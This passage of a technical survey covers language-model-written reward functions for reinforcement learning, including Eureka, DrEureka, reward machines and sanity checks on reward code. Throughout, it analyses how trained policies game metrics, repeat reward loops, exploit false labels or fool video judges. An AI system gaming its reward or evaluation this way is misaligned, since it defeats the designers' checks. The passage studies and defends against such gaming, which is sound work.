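| Reward | What the policy does | Task metric | Block in bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Taps the block again and again | 0% | 0% |
| B | Drops the block in the bucket, with some fumbles | 80% | 80% |
| C | Pushes the block against the outside of the bucket | 98% | 0% |

Reward A repeats the mistake of the bonus for opening the door, and the search removes it. But the search also rejects B, the only reward that teaches the task, and picks C, so the next 16 drafts will be variations on C. The problem isn't visible in the reflection, which lists a success rate of 98%.

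One of Eureka's two-handed tasks is to pick up a block and put it into a bucket, but its metric is whether the block is within 20 centimetres of the bucket. In the kettle task, success means that the spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket, and the formula doesn't include water. The policies that scored 91% may well have poured, but a policy that held the kettle level beside the bucket would have scored just as well.

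A larger search makes this problem worse. If one draft in 50 exploits the metric and outscores every draft that teaches the task properly, the chance of at least one such draft is 28% among 16 independent drafts, 80% among 80 and over 99.9% among 400. In Eureka, drafts after the first round are not independent because they descend from earlier winners, so an exploit that appears early is likely to be passed on. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the task metric has become a second proxy, which the search optimizes just as training optimizes the reward.

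Selection can also miss ordinary reward gaming. Eureka scores a reward function by the highest value that the metric reaches during training. If a policy learns the task and later abandons it for something that gets more reward, the reward function keeps its peak score. The published record shows this pattern for a human-written reward on a task in which one hand throws an object to the other. Success peaked at 33% and had fallen to 3% at the last recorded point, although the average distance to the target, which the reward penalises, had not increased. The difference may have been measurement noise, but the paper lists the reward's success rate as 33%.

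### DrEureka: when the simulator is the flaw

A simulator is an imperfect measure of what a robot should do. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which adapts Eureka for real robots, describes how a policy can often score higher in simulation by overdriving the motors or moving unnaturally. The search therefore favours reward functions that lack safety terms, such as a penalty on large motor forces.

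If engineers add these safety terms by hand at the end, a term that is too strong may make the robot so cautious that it hardly moves. DrEureka instead asks GPT-4 from the start to write rewards that also encourage stability and smooth movement, so that GPT-4 can balance the safety terms against the rest. The search still picks the winner by its score in simulation, with no preference for safety, so a candidate with weak safety terms can win.

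The other half of the method is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy can cope with conditions it hasn't met. DrEureka first tests the winning policy with one physical property changed at a time, such as friction, to find the range in which it still works. GPT-4 then writes 16 configurations, each setting which properties to vary and how widely. Ma and colleagues trained policies on each configuration and tested them on a four-legged robot, which had to walk at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track.

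| Training set-up | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reward and randomisation | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, without safety instructions or randomisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka's reward, without randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka's reward, human randomisation | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 configurations | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 configurations | 1.83 | 5.00 |

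The second and third rows are the most informative because neither used randomisation and they differ mainly in the safety instruction. The robot walked about as far as with the human design when the instruction was included, but did not walk at all when it was left out. This is strong evidence that a reward with the best score in simulation can fail completely outside it, though it comes from one robot and one task.

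The best configuration's result slightly overstates how well the method works, because Ma and colleagues could identify that configuration only by testing all 16 on the real robot. The gap between best and average was wider when a robot hand had to rotate a cube for 20 seconds. The best policy turned the cube 9.4 radians and the average policy 4.7, compared with 3.2 for the human-designed policy. But the average policy tended to drop the cube before the time was up, which the human-designed policy never did.

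DrEureka also trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no human design to compare against. The robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, even though the simulator cannot model how the ball deforms.

### Replacing the metric with a judge

For many tasks, nobody has a good metric. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, give the example of a racing agent that should win while showing good sportsmanship. They divide earlier systems by how they judge candidates. CARD (2024), like Eureka, assumes a task metric or a known correct reward. REvolve (2024), a system for autonomous driving, relies on people's feedback about the trained agents. Human feedback avoids the need for a formula, but people must do more work with every candidate, which defeats much of the purpose of an automated search.

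A system developed at Sony AI for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 uses a model for most of the judging. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, and a filter picks five for training. GPT-4.1 then compares the five trained agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts its choices into a ranking. A person watches only the top-ranked agent, and their comments go into the next prompt.

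Training is much slower here than in Eureka's simulator. A full run takes about ten days on one A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Even with runs cut to a fifth of that length, the 20 agents in a search need about 40 days of machine time. At the same rate, training 400 candidates, as Eureka does, would take more than two years.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues compared their agents with GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, whose reward function had been refined by experts over time. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents. They ran each version of the search ten times.

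| Search | Valid agents | Better than Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Searching over more candidates helped somewhat, but human comments helped more, even though they covered only one agent per round. As a judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with human raters 74% of the time, close to the 79% rate at which the raters agreed with one another. But when a model also wrote the comments, most of the searches ended with agents that collided too much or left the track too often. Some of these failures may not have been gaming, but the system had no outside feedback to correct them.

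Earlier work on racing agents had used collision time to measure sportsmanship. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues added time off the track because some agents were gaining places by taking illegal shortcuts. Those agents would have scored well on a metric based only on finishing position and collisions. The experiment was research on a commercial game, covered one car on one track, and does not show that the method is used in production.

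*Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with no human in the loop. Before writing any reward, GPT-4o draws a graph of the task, in which each node is a stage, such as "button unpressed", and each edge is the movement that leads to the next stage. Ordinary motion planning handles the simple movements, and the system writes rewards only for those that involve complicated contact. Gemini 1.5 Pro then watches videos of the trained policy, describes what went wrong and suggests changes.

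The graph is meant to handle long tasks. Yao and colleagues report an average success rate of 93.7% on four ManiSkill2 tasks, higher than with expert rewards. Reward gaming is still a concern because GPT-4o writes both the reward and the success condition for each learned step. If it misunderstands a step, both can contain the same mistake, and only the model watching the video can catch it. A video judge can be fooled too, as happened with the simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera.

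### Searching less

Other work tries to reduce the number of training runs. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, splits the reward into its components and gives each one an uncertainty score:

U = 1 − max(text similarity, semantic similarity)

The similarities are measured between a component's code and the code of other components that the system might reuse. The language model rewrites components with high scores. Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials, then tunes the constants in each component separately. On Eureka's 29 tasks, Mo reports better results at a lower cost.

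Some independent evidence supports concentrating on constants. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues adjusted the weights in their generated racing rewards to match their best one, and the adjusted rewards correlated almost perfectly with it. GPT-4o had apparently kept proposing much the same components with different weights. A numerical method can search over weights without further calls to a language model.

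The uncertainty score is less convincing because it measures how unusual a piece of code is, not how likely it is to be wrong. Changing the minus to a plus in the correct term `-distance(hand, cube)` rewards the hand for staying away from the cube, but alters only one character in 21. If the correct term is among those compared, the faulty one gets a score of at most 0.05. Tuning components separately also has a weakness, because the best setting for speed alone may make the robot fall over.

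*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* avoids the search entirely. In a single exchange, GPT-4o splits the task into subtasks and writes a function Φ that measures progress through them. The reward is potential-based shaping plus a bonus for success:

R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + bonus

Here s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. In the grid world, let Φ be 0.1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed, with γ at 0.99. Opening the door adds 0.099 to the reward. Closing it at the next step subtracts 0.1, which discounting reduces to 0.099, so the two cancel exactly and the agent gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing the door.

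The same cancellation happens for any Φ, even a badly written one, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best, though a poor Φ can still slow learning. On two of the harder manipulation tasks, the method succeeded nearly every time, while the competing methods, which did not include Eureka, succeeded less than 15% of the time. The guarantee covers only the shaping, not the bonus, so if the success condition accepts a block beside the bucket, the best policy may still be to leave it there.

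## Generating the reward as an automaton

Potential-based shaping stops an agent from collecting the same bonus forever, however badly the language model writes the potential function. A reward machine makes a similar fault easy to find. It represents the task as a small graph of stages, with a reward on each step between stages, so anyone can list every cycle and add up its rewards. But the graph doesn't include the program that decides whether a step has happened, and a mistake in that program can reward the agent for a step it hasn't taken.

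### The parts of a reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from a set P of events that are true or false at any moment, such as "the agent holds the key". A simple reward machine over these events is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, which are stages of the task rather than states of the environment.
- u₀ is the stage in which the machine starts.
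- F is a set of final stages, which end the task.
- δᵤ(u, σ) is the transition function. It gives the next stage when the machine is in stage u and σ is the set of events that are true.
- δᵣ(u, σ) is the reward for that transition.

A separate program, the labelling function L(s, a, s′), takes the environment's state before an action, the action, and the state after it, and returns the events σ. After each action, the machine uses σ to update its state and output a reward.

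The machine's current stage records what has happened so far. In one example, a robot earns a reward for entering an office only if it has already fetched coffee and has not broken any decorations on the way. A function of the robot's current position alone cannot express this, because the same step into the office is sometimes worth 1 and sometimes 0. The policy therefore receives the machine's stage as an extra input.

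### A machine for the key, the door and the goal

Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write a reward machine for the key-and-door grid world. With plainer names, it has four stages and these transitions:

```
no key    -- picks up key -->  has key     +0.2
has key   -- loses key    -->  no key      -0.2
has key   -- door is open -->  door open   +0.3
door open -- at goal      -->  finished    +1.0
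```

In every other case, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. The table traces a good run, and a bad one in which the agent repeatedly picks up the key and drops it.

| Step | Good run | Bad run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Picks up the key, +0.2 | Picks up the key, +0.2 |
| 5 | Walks, 0 | Drops it, −0.2 |
| 6 | Walks, 0 | Picks it up, +0.2 |
| 7 | Walks, 0 | Drops it, −0.2 |
| 10 | Opens the door, +0.3 | Picks it up, +0.2 |
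| 15 | Reaches the goal, +1.0 | Drops it, −0.2 |
| Total after step 15 | 1.5 | 0 |

An agent that opens and closes the door until time runs out gets a total reward of 0.5, because the automaton rewards opening the door only once. The hand-shaped code for the same grid world gave a reward for every opening.

### Adding up the loops

This machine has only one loop through more than one stage, from "no key" to "has key" and back, and its rewards sum to 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Each stage also has a self-loop with a reward of 0, for steps on which nothing relevant happens. Self-loops matter because many faults take that form. For example, the Text2Reward code that gave a reward of 1.0 for every step in which a cabinet door stayed still would appear in a machine as a self-loop with a reward of +1.0 at the first stage.

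If GPT-4o had left out the penalty for losing the key, each loop of picking up and dropping it would earn +0.2. With 250 steps allowed and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that repeated this loop from step 4 onwards would earn about 9.2 from the machine, discounted to the first pickup. Going on to the door and the goal would earn about 1.4. A short program can find this flaw without training an agent, by listing the loops and flagging any with a positive total. For large graphs, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can detect such a loop without listing them all.

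The obvious fix is to restore the −0.2. Deleting the transition from "has key" to "no key" would also remove the loop, but the machine would stay in "has key" after the agent dropped the key. GPT-4o's first machine for a related task was missing the same kind of transition, and a person had to point it out.

With discounting, the two rewards don't cancel exactly. A pickup followed at once by a drop leaves 0.2 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.002. This is harmless here because repeating it forever earns about 0.1, less than the 0.2 for keeping the key. A pickup reward of 0.198 would make the sum exactly zero, as in potential-based shaping.

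Creus Castanver and colleagues sketch a proof that the best policy under a machine is also the best for the original task if two conditions hold. No loop can give a positive total reward, and the final reward must exceed everything the agent can collect without finishing. The key-and-door machine meets both conditions, giving 1.0 for the goal and at most 0.5 before it. But the claim is too strong when discounting makes speed matter. A machine with no loops could give a reward of 0.1 for an optional detour, and the agent would take the detour if it added only a few steps.

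They also state that all their machines meet the loop condition, but the one they print for a robot arm does not. The arm has to approach an object, grasp it and bring it to a goal. Apart from self-loops, which pay nothing, the machine has four loops:

| Loop | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start → near object → start | +0.20 − 0.20 | 0 |
| Start → grasping → start | +0.40 − 0.40 | 0 |
| Grasping → object near goal → grasping | +0.80 − 0.80 | 0 |
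| Start → near object → grasping → start | +0.20 + 0.40 − 0.40 | +0.20 |

A robot that approaches the object, grips it and lets go earns 0.20 each time, so fifteen rounds earn more than the 2.9 that the machine gives for completing the task. Four short sums would have been enough to find this fault. To remove it, the designer could set both the penalty for letting go and the reward for going straight from start to grasping to 0.60. The fault may not have come from GPT-4o, because a person had rescaled some of the rewards after the robot learned to grasp the object and leave it where it was. The loop evidently didn't ruin training, since on most tasks the robots did better than robots rewarded only for success.

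Other mistakes are just as easy to check for. The machine for a Minecraft-like game, in which the agent needs wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, lists all four rewards as if they belonged to the first transition. As written, it would reward the agent only for getting wood. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the code that ran was probably different. A program could catch this kind of mistake by checking that every reward belongs to a transition that exists.

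### What the loop check misses

Some flagged loops can't happen. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use a simulated room in which objects vanish when the agent picks them up, so a loop that requires picking up the same red box twice is harmless. Seeing this requires knowing the room as well as the graph. Other positive loops are intended. One of their grid-world tasks is to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle repeatedly, so the machine should give a reward on every round.

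The more serious gap is the labelling function, which detects events and passes them to the machine. The machine gives a reward of 0.3 when it receives the event "door is open", even if the door is closed. A reviewer can check every stage and reward value in the machine and still not know how reliably the labelling function detects that event.

### How language models write the machines

In ARM-FM, one language model writes the machine and a second criticises it over several rounds. The second model is instructed to look for unintended loops and for rewards that allow reward hacking, but this relies on the model's judgement when simple addition would be enough. A person can also take over as critic. The first model then writes the labelling function as short Python functions that read the simulator's internal state and return true or false.

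People had to correct the machines for three of the seven sets of environments. The problems were the missing transition for a dropped key, the rewards for the robot arm, and a machine with too few intermediate rewards. On three hard grid worlds, only the agent with the machine learned. The others were an agent with only the sparse reward, one with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself. None of these used generated reward code, so the result shows that intermediate rewards help but not that they have to come from an automaton.

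ARM-FM's labels have no measured error rate. They are exact if the code is correct, but one function tests whether the agent has entered the goal room by checking whether it is in the five leftmost columns. A comment in the code calls this an "example check". If the goal room were elsewhere on the map, the machine would reward the agent for entering the wrong place. Creus Castanver and colleagues also had open models write machines for 1,000 small tasks and used another language model to judge the results. Larger models did better, and one model, Mistral-Small, was better at writing the graph than the labelling code.

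LARL-RM, an earlier system described in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024), uses a generated automaton as a hint. It is designed for cases where the environment already gives the right reward and the agent must work out the rule behind it. GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted to act as an expert on American traffic rules, lists the steps for turning right at a junction, matches them to events such as a green light or a pedestrian, and turns the list into stages and transitions. The resulting automaton accepts sequences of events that might earn a reward and rejects the rest, but it assigns no rewards itself. A solver then looks for the smallest reward machine that fits both the automaton and the rewards the agent has received so far.

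If the agent earns a reward for a sequence that the automaton rejects, the system adds this counterexample to the prompt and asks for a new automaton. After a fixed number of attempts, the system continues without an automaton. In one of the two traffic tasks, the first automaton required the car to pass through a particular junction, although any route counted. GPT-3.5-Turbo removed the requirement after a counterexample. Learning was about 30% faster than without the automaton, averaged over five runs. Two tasks are too few to estimate an accuracy rate, and the system assumes its labels are correct.

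The correction also catches an automaton only when it accepts too little. One that accepts too much never produces a counterexample, so an automaton that accepts everything is always compatible, though useless. Since the counterexamples come from the true reward, the method can't repair a reward that was wrong from the start.

RM-VLM starts from a task in plain language and images of the scene. Parac and Ardon used one open model, Gemma-4-31B, for every step. The model first reads all the tasks for an environment and writes a shared list of events. For each task, it then writes a small machine for every independent part, and a program combines the machines. For "open both the drawer and the window", one machine tracks the drawer and another tracks the window, so the model doesn't have to write out both possible orders. When the model had to write a single machine for this task, it failed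 in all ten attempts.

The 12 tasks cover a grid world, a robot arm and the room with vanishing objects. The model attempted each task ten times, and 114 of the 120 machines it generated matched one written by an expert. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions applied to the same events. With the expert's list of events, all 120 matched, compared with 87 when the model wrote one machine for the whole task.

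These are good results, but the test covers only part of the reward. It counted two machines as matching if they accepted the same sequences of up to 15 labels. It didn't compare the rewards on their transitions, so a machine could pass even if an agent could collect extra reward by repeating a loop. Parac and Ardon also trained their policies on the expert's machines, so nobody has shown how agents behave under the generated ones.

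### How often the labels are wrong

In RM-VLM, Gemma looks at images and judges whether each event is true. In the grid world, its labels were 99.6% accurate. In the room, where pickups are rare, it missed about 3% of the events, and about 1% of those it reported were false. The robot scene was harder:

| Event | Share of images where true | Accuracy of labels | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
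|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 48.2% |
| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 45.5% |
| Drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 63.9% |
| Cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 83.0% |

For the window, the labels were worse than always giving the same answer. The wording of the events gives a reviewer no reason to expect that "window unlocked" is reliable and "window fully open" is not.

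To limit the damage, RM-VLM keeps a probability for each stage instead of committing to one. Suppose the task is to reach a red object, and 5% of the model's reports are false. Every object in the grid world has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" with no shape is suspicious, and the system still assigns a 94% probability that the agent has not arrived. If the model reports "red" and "circle" together, the probability that the agent has arrived rises to 84%. This calculation needs the error rate for each event, which somebody has to estimate from correctly labelled recordings.

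Parac and Ardon then randomly flipped correct labels in a grid-world task where the agent has to visit six objects in a partly fixed order.

| Labels flipped | Runs with the machine in a wrong stage | Success when trusting labels | Success with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

Small error rates do so much harm because one false label can move the machine to the wrong stage, where it may stay for the rest of the run. The harm also depends on the learning algorithm. When the robot had to close and lock both the drawer and the window, one algorithm succeeded 53% of the time with Gemma's labels and 97% with perfect ones. Another reached 92% with Gemma's labels.

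A related approach learns the reward machine from noisy labels. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac and Nodari (2026) look for the machine that best explains the runs with the least uncertain labels. They report that agents using the learned machines did about as well as agents using handcrafted ones.

### Gaming a false label

Random errors mostly make learning harder, while an agent gains more from errors it can cause. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, describe a car that must not run a red light but can see only what is in front of it, so it can't see the light when it reverses across a junction. If the light is usually green, the most likely label is that the car did not run a red light. The car therefore has an incentive to reverse through the junction instead of waiting, even though the rule against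 red lights in the graph is correct.

Keeping probabilities doesn't always help. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but one square contains pyrite that the robot believes is gold with probability 0.6. If the system treats each dig as new evidence, three digs in that square raise its belief that the robot has gold to 94%. The second and third digs add no information, because the square either contains gold or doesn't.

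RM-VLM probably has the same problem, since it treats the errors in successive images as independent. In the example with the red object, a single false "red" shifts the belief that the agent has arrived by about 6%. If the same false label persisted for 20 images and nothing else changed, that belief would reach roughly 70%. RM-VLM sets the reward according to this belief, so the agent could get most of the reward by standing wherever the error occurs.

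A graph without positive loops limits the reward an agent can get from false labels. The total reward is the sum along a path through the graph, and no path through the key-and-door machine adds up to more than 1.5. So an agent could get the full reward for a task it hasn't done, but not an unlimited amount. The robot-arm machine has no such limit. If the label for a successful grasp flickered on and off, a hand resting beside the object would collect 0.20 per round.

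Measured accuracy is a poor guide to this risk because it is calculated from recordings of other behaviour. Suppose an image model labels the door as open whenever the agent stands directly in front of it, and the agent stands in front of a closed door in 1% of the recorded images. The label could be 99% accurate and still give a reward of 0.3 to every agent that walks up to the closed door with the key, so training would favour that behaviour.

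The RM-VLM experiments hardly test for this. In the robot scene and the room, the policies learned from fixed recordings, so they could not find new errors through exploration. Agents explored only in the grid world, where the labels were almost perfect.

### When to use an automaton

Reward machines suit tasks, such as a delivery with several stops, in which events have to happen in a certain order or must never happen, and in which a program can detect those events reliably. Their finite number of stages rules out some tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine can't keep an unlimited count, so it could not check that a robot has returned as many cups as it took if the number of cups has no upper limit.

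Free-form reward code is better than an automaton when success is a matter of degree, as with speed, smoothness or distance. The robot arm's reward machine gives no reward until the hand is near the object, so the robot has to get there by chance or with an exploration bonus. A single distance term would guide it from the first step. Parac and Ardon tried to fill such gaps by having Gemma estimate progress from images, but this made little difference to final success.

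A designer can also combine the two. In the general definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues, each stage supplies a whole reward function instead of fixed numbers, and an ordinary reward function is a machine with one stage. The code for each stage could then include its own distance term. But the total reward for a loop would depend on how the agent moved, so adding up the numbers on the graph would not be enough to rule out a loop that the agent could repeat to gain reward.

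## Checking reward code before training

Free-form reward code has no graph whose loops a program can add up, so a reviewer has to work out by hand which behaviour earns the most. This takes some arithmetic but no training run. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight sanity checks for the purpose and apply them to 19 publications on self-driving cars, all with rewards designed by people. The checks work equally well on generated code, with a few extra questions about the code itself. A reviewer can ask, in this order:

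1. Does each variable mean what its name suggests?
2. What are the sign, unit and range of each component?
3. Which component dominates over a whole episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish?
4. Does the agent receive a bonus once or at every step?
5. Can it collect the bonus in a loop?
6. Does it gain by ending the episode early or by prolonging it?
7. Which part of the task has no component at all?

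Here is a short function to practise on:

```
def reward(env_reward, action):
    forward_term = 0.02 if action == 2 else 0
    return env_reward + forward_term
```

The code is a minimal version of a reward that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for the key-and-door task on an 8×8 grid, in experiments by Wang, Tang and colleagues. The variable `env_reward` is the grid world's own goal reward, 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). The Farama Foundation's documentation does not give the number of steps allowed, but *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives 640 for this grid. *StructRL* (2026) uses 360 for the 6×6 version. Both numbers are ten times the square of the grid's side.

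### Names, signs and sizes

Comparing generated code with the environment's documentation shows whether its names and numbers mean what the language model assumed. The grid world numbers its actions from 0, so `action == 2` means moving forward. A model that counted from 1 would have written `action == 3` and rewarded the agent for trying to pick things up. The door's state is easier to get wrong, because 0 means open, 1 means closed and 2 means locked. Python treats 0 as false, so the line `0.1 if door_state else 0` gives the bonus only while the door is closed or locked.

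It also matters whether the agent can observe the variables that the reward depends on. The goal reward depends on the number of steps taken, which a picture of the grid does not show, so the same move into the goal can earn different amounts even when the picture is the same. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) therefore replaces this reward with one equal to the step limit for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step.

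A reviewer can check signs and ranges by calculating each component at a few states, such as the start, the halfway point and the finished task. Two such calculations are enough to show that the spin penalty in Eureka's robot-hand reward shrinks as the object spins faster. Units matter most where the code squares a number or puts it in an exponent. A tilt of 90 degrees is 1.57 radians, so squaring it gives 8,100 in degrees but about 2.5 in radians.

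The size of a component at one step is a poor guide to its influence on the return. In the example, reaching the goal on step 50 earns 0.93, about 46 times the bonus for one forward action. But an agent that moves forward for all 640 steps collects 12.8 before discounting, about 14 times the goal reward. A large component can also have no effect on which behaviour is best, as when every episode has the same length and the agent gets 5 at every step whatever it does.

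Two components may also overlap in what they measure. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both count damage to the car, so someone who reads either number alone would underestimate how much that damage weighs. But the collision penalty also covers harm to other people, and the repair costs also cover wear, so deleting either penalty would leave one of these uncounted.

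### Bonuses that add up

A bonus's condition usually determines whether the agent gets it once or at every step. `door_just_opened` is true only at the step when the door opens, while `door_is_open` is true at every step until the door closes. The door may open again, so a bonus meant to be given once per episode also needs a flag that records whether the agent has received it. The code must reset this flag at the start of each episode, or the agent will get the bonus only once in all of training.

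Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe how a repeated bonus can outweigh the reward for the task itself. In one example, a robot learning to ride a bicycle to a distant goal gets an extra reward for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

To look for a loop, the reviewer picks a state in which the agent earns the bonus and finds the shortest way to earn it again. In the example, this takes one action, because the grid world accepts a forward action even when a wall blocks the way. An agent facing a wall can therefore collect 0.02 at every step without moving.

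Wang, Tang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. Over n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

0.02 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.99)

Over 640 steps, this comes to 2.00. An agent that reaches the goal on step 50 gets a goal reward of 0.93, which is worth 0.57 when discounted to the start, plus at most 0.79 in bonuses on the way. The table compares these two behaviours with two others. The 18-step route is the direct one in an example layout from *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning*.

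| Behaviour | Goal reward | Forward bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 18 steps | 0.82 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Reach the goal in 50 steps | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.36 |
| Walk around the edge of a 3×6 room until time runs out | 0 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Push against a wall until time runs out | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The ranking is the reverse of what the designer wants, and it even puts slow success above fast success. The figures overstate the reward for the first two behaviours because they count every step as a forward action, although the agent must also turn, pick up the key and open the door.

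How small would the bonus have to be? Suppose the agent has taken 49 steps, stands in front of the goal and gets a bonus b for each forward action. If it goes in, it earns b and 0.93, and the episode ends. If it keeps moving forward elsewhere, it earns b now and b at every later step. Ignoring the time limit, the later bonuses are worth

b × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = b × γ ÷ (1 − γ) = 99b

So staying out of the goal is better when 99b is more than 0.93, so when b is above about 0.009. The bonus of 0.02 is roughly twice that.

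The same calculation works for any task that ends at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus available at every step must stay below about 1% of the goal reward. Without discounting, the agent in the example would give up 590 further bonuses by entering the goal on step 50, so the limit would fall to about 0.0016.

A penalty at every step has the opposite effect and can make it worthwhile to end the episode by any means. Suppose the penalty is 0.02 and the grid contains lava that ends the episode. An agent that has not found the goal loses about 2.0 by wandering until time runs out but only 0.02 by stepping into adjacent lava.

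A reviewer can't do these calculations from the reward function alone, because they also require the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and, for a robot, the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues studied ten publications in detail and found that only one thoroughly described the reward function and all of these other details.

### Ranking whole rollouts

Most people would struggle to give a car journey a score, but they can easily say which of two journeys is better. Knox and colleagues base a check for reward functions on this. They choose two rollouts that everyone would rank the same way, calculate the return of each and see whether the returns give the same ranking. In their example, one car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten publications they examined. In seven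 of those nine, the car that crashed had the higher return.

A stricter version of the check asks how much risk the reward function accepts. Let A be the crash, B staying parked and C a successful journey, and let G be the return. The function is indifferent between staying parked and driving when the probability p of success satisfies

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

Suppose a car on a 10-kilometre journey earns 1 for each kilometre and loses 10 for a collision. Completing the journey is worth 10, crashing halfway is worth 5 − 10 = −5, and staying parked is worth 0. Driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked whenever the chance of success is above one third. This holds even if almost two journeys in three end in a crash, which is about one collision for every 10 kilometres driven. For driving to score higher only when the car averages more than a million kilometres per collision,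 the penalty would have to be about a million.

None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the most cautious reward, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still be acceptable. The human figures are rough, and one of the rewards was for a racing video game, which shouldn't be judged by real road safety. But the gap is so large that better estimates would hardly change the conclusion.

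A severe crash penalty may teach the car never to move, because early in training it crashes whenever it drives. Knox and colleagues argue that the reward should still describe the task, not the driver's current skill. They suggest starting from a better policy or increasing the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. This seems right for a reward meant to define good driving, although increasing the penalty gives the engineer a second schedule to design.

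### What has no component

To find what the code leaves out, a reviewer can write the task as a sentence and look for a reward component that corresponds to each part. The grid world's task description is "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". In the example, the goal is the only part with a component, which is acceptable because the agent can't reach the goal without the key and the door. The forward bonus doesn't correspond to any part of the task, so it is shaping.

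An omission is more serious when the agent can succeed without doing the missing part. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward that measures progress but not the effect on passengers. It doesn't penalize harsh acceleration, so the car may learn to jolt its passengers on the way to the destination. Their list of what a driving reward might have to cover includes travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, and effects on pedestrians and other road users.

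Matching components to the task also separates outcomes from advice about how to achieve them, which is called shaping. Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly included shaping in their rewards. One penalised changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 in detail, and none of those eight specified which part of the reward was shaping.

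Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the shaping separately and reporting the return for each. This should be easy with generated code, since the prompt can ask for two functions. Separating them also makes later changes safer. The reviewer can adjust the shaping if an agent learns slowly, but should change the true reward only after finding out something new about what people want.

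### Potential-based shaping

Once shaping is in a function of its own, a designer can make it potential-based, the form that left the agent nothing to gain from opening and closing the door. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. For a move from state s to state s′, it adds the following to the reward, where Φ(s) is called the potential of s:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

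Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what this adds to the return over an episode. If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted shaping is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every state between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus. A sum that collapses like this is called telescoping, and all that remains is

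γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence. Going around a loop only adds pairs of terms that cancel, so it doesn't change the total.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that only potential-based shaping can offer the guarantee without assumptions about the environment and its reward. A different formula may still be harmless in a particular task, but someone has to check that it is.

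The forward bonus was presumably meant to encourage progress, so the rewritten bonus should depend on the remaining distance. Let `moves_left` be the number of forward moves still needed on the shortest route to the goal via the key and the door.

```
def potential(moves_left, episode_over):
    return 0 if episode_over else -0.02 * moves_left

def reward(env_reward, left_before, left_after, episode_over):
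    shaping = (0.99 * potential(left_after, episode_over)
               - potential(left_before, False))
    return env_reward + shaping
```

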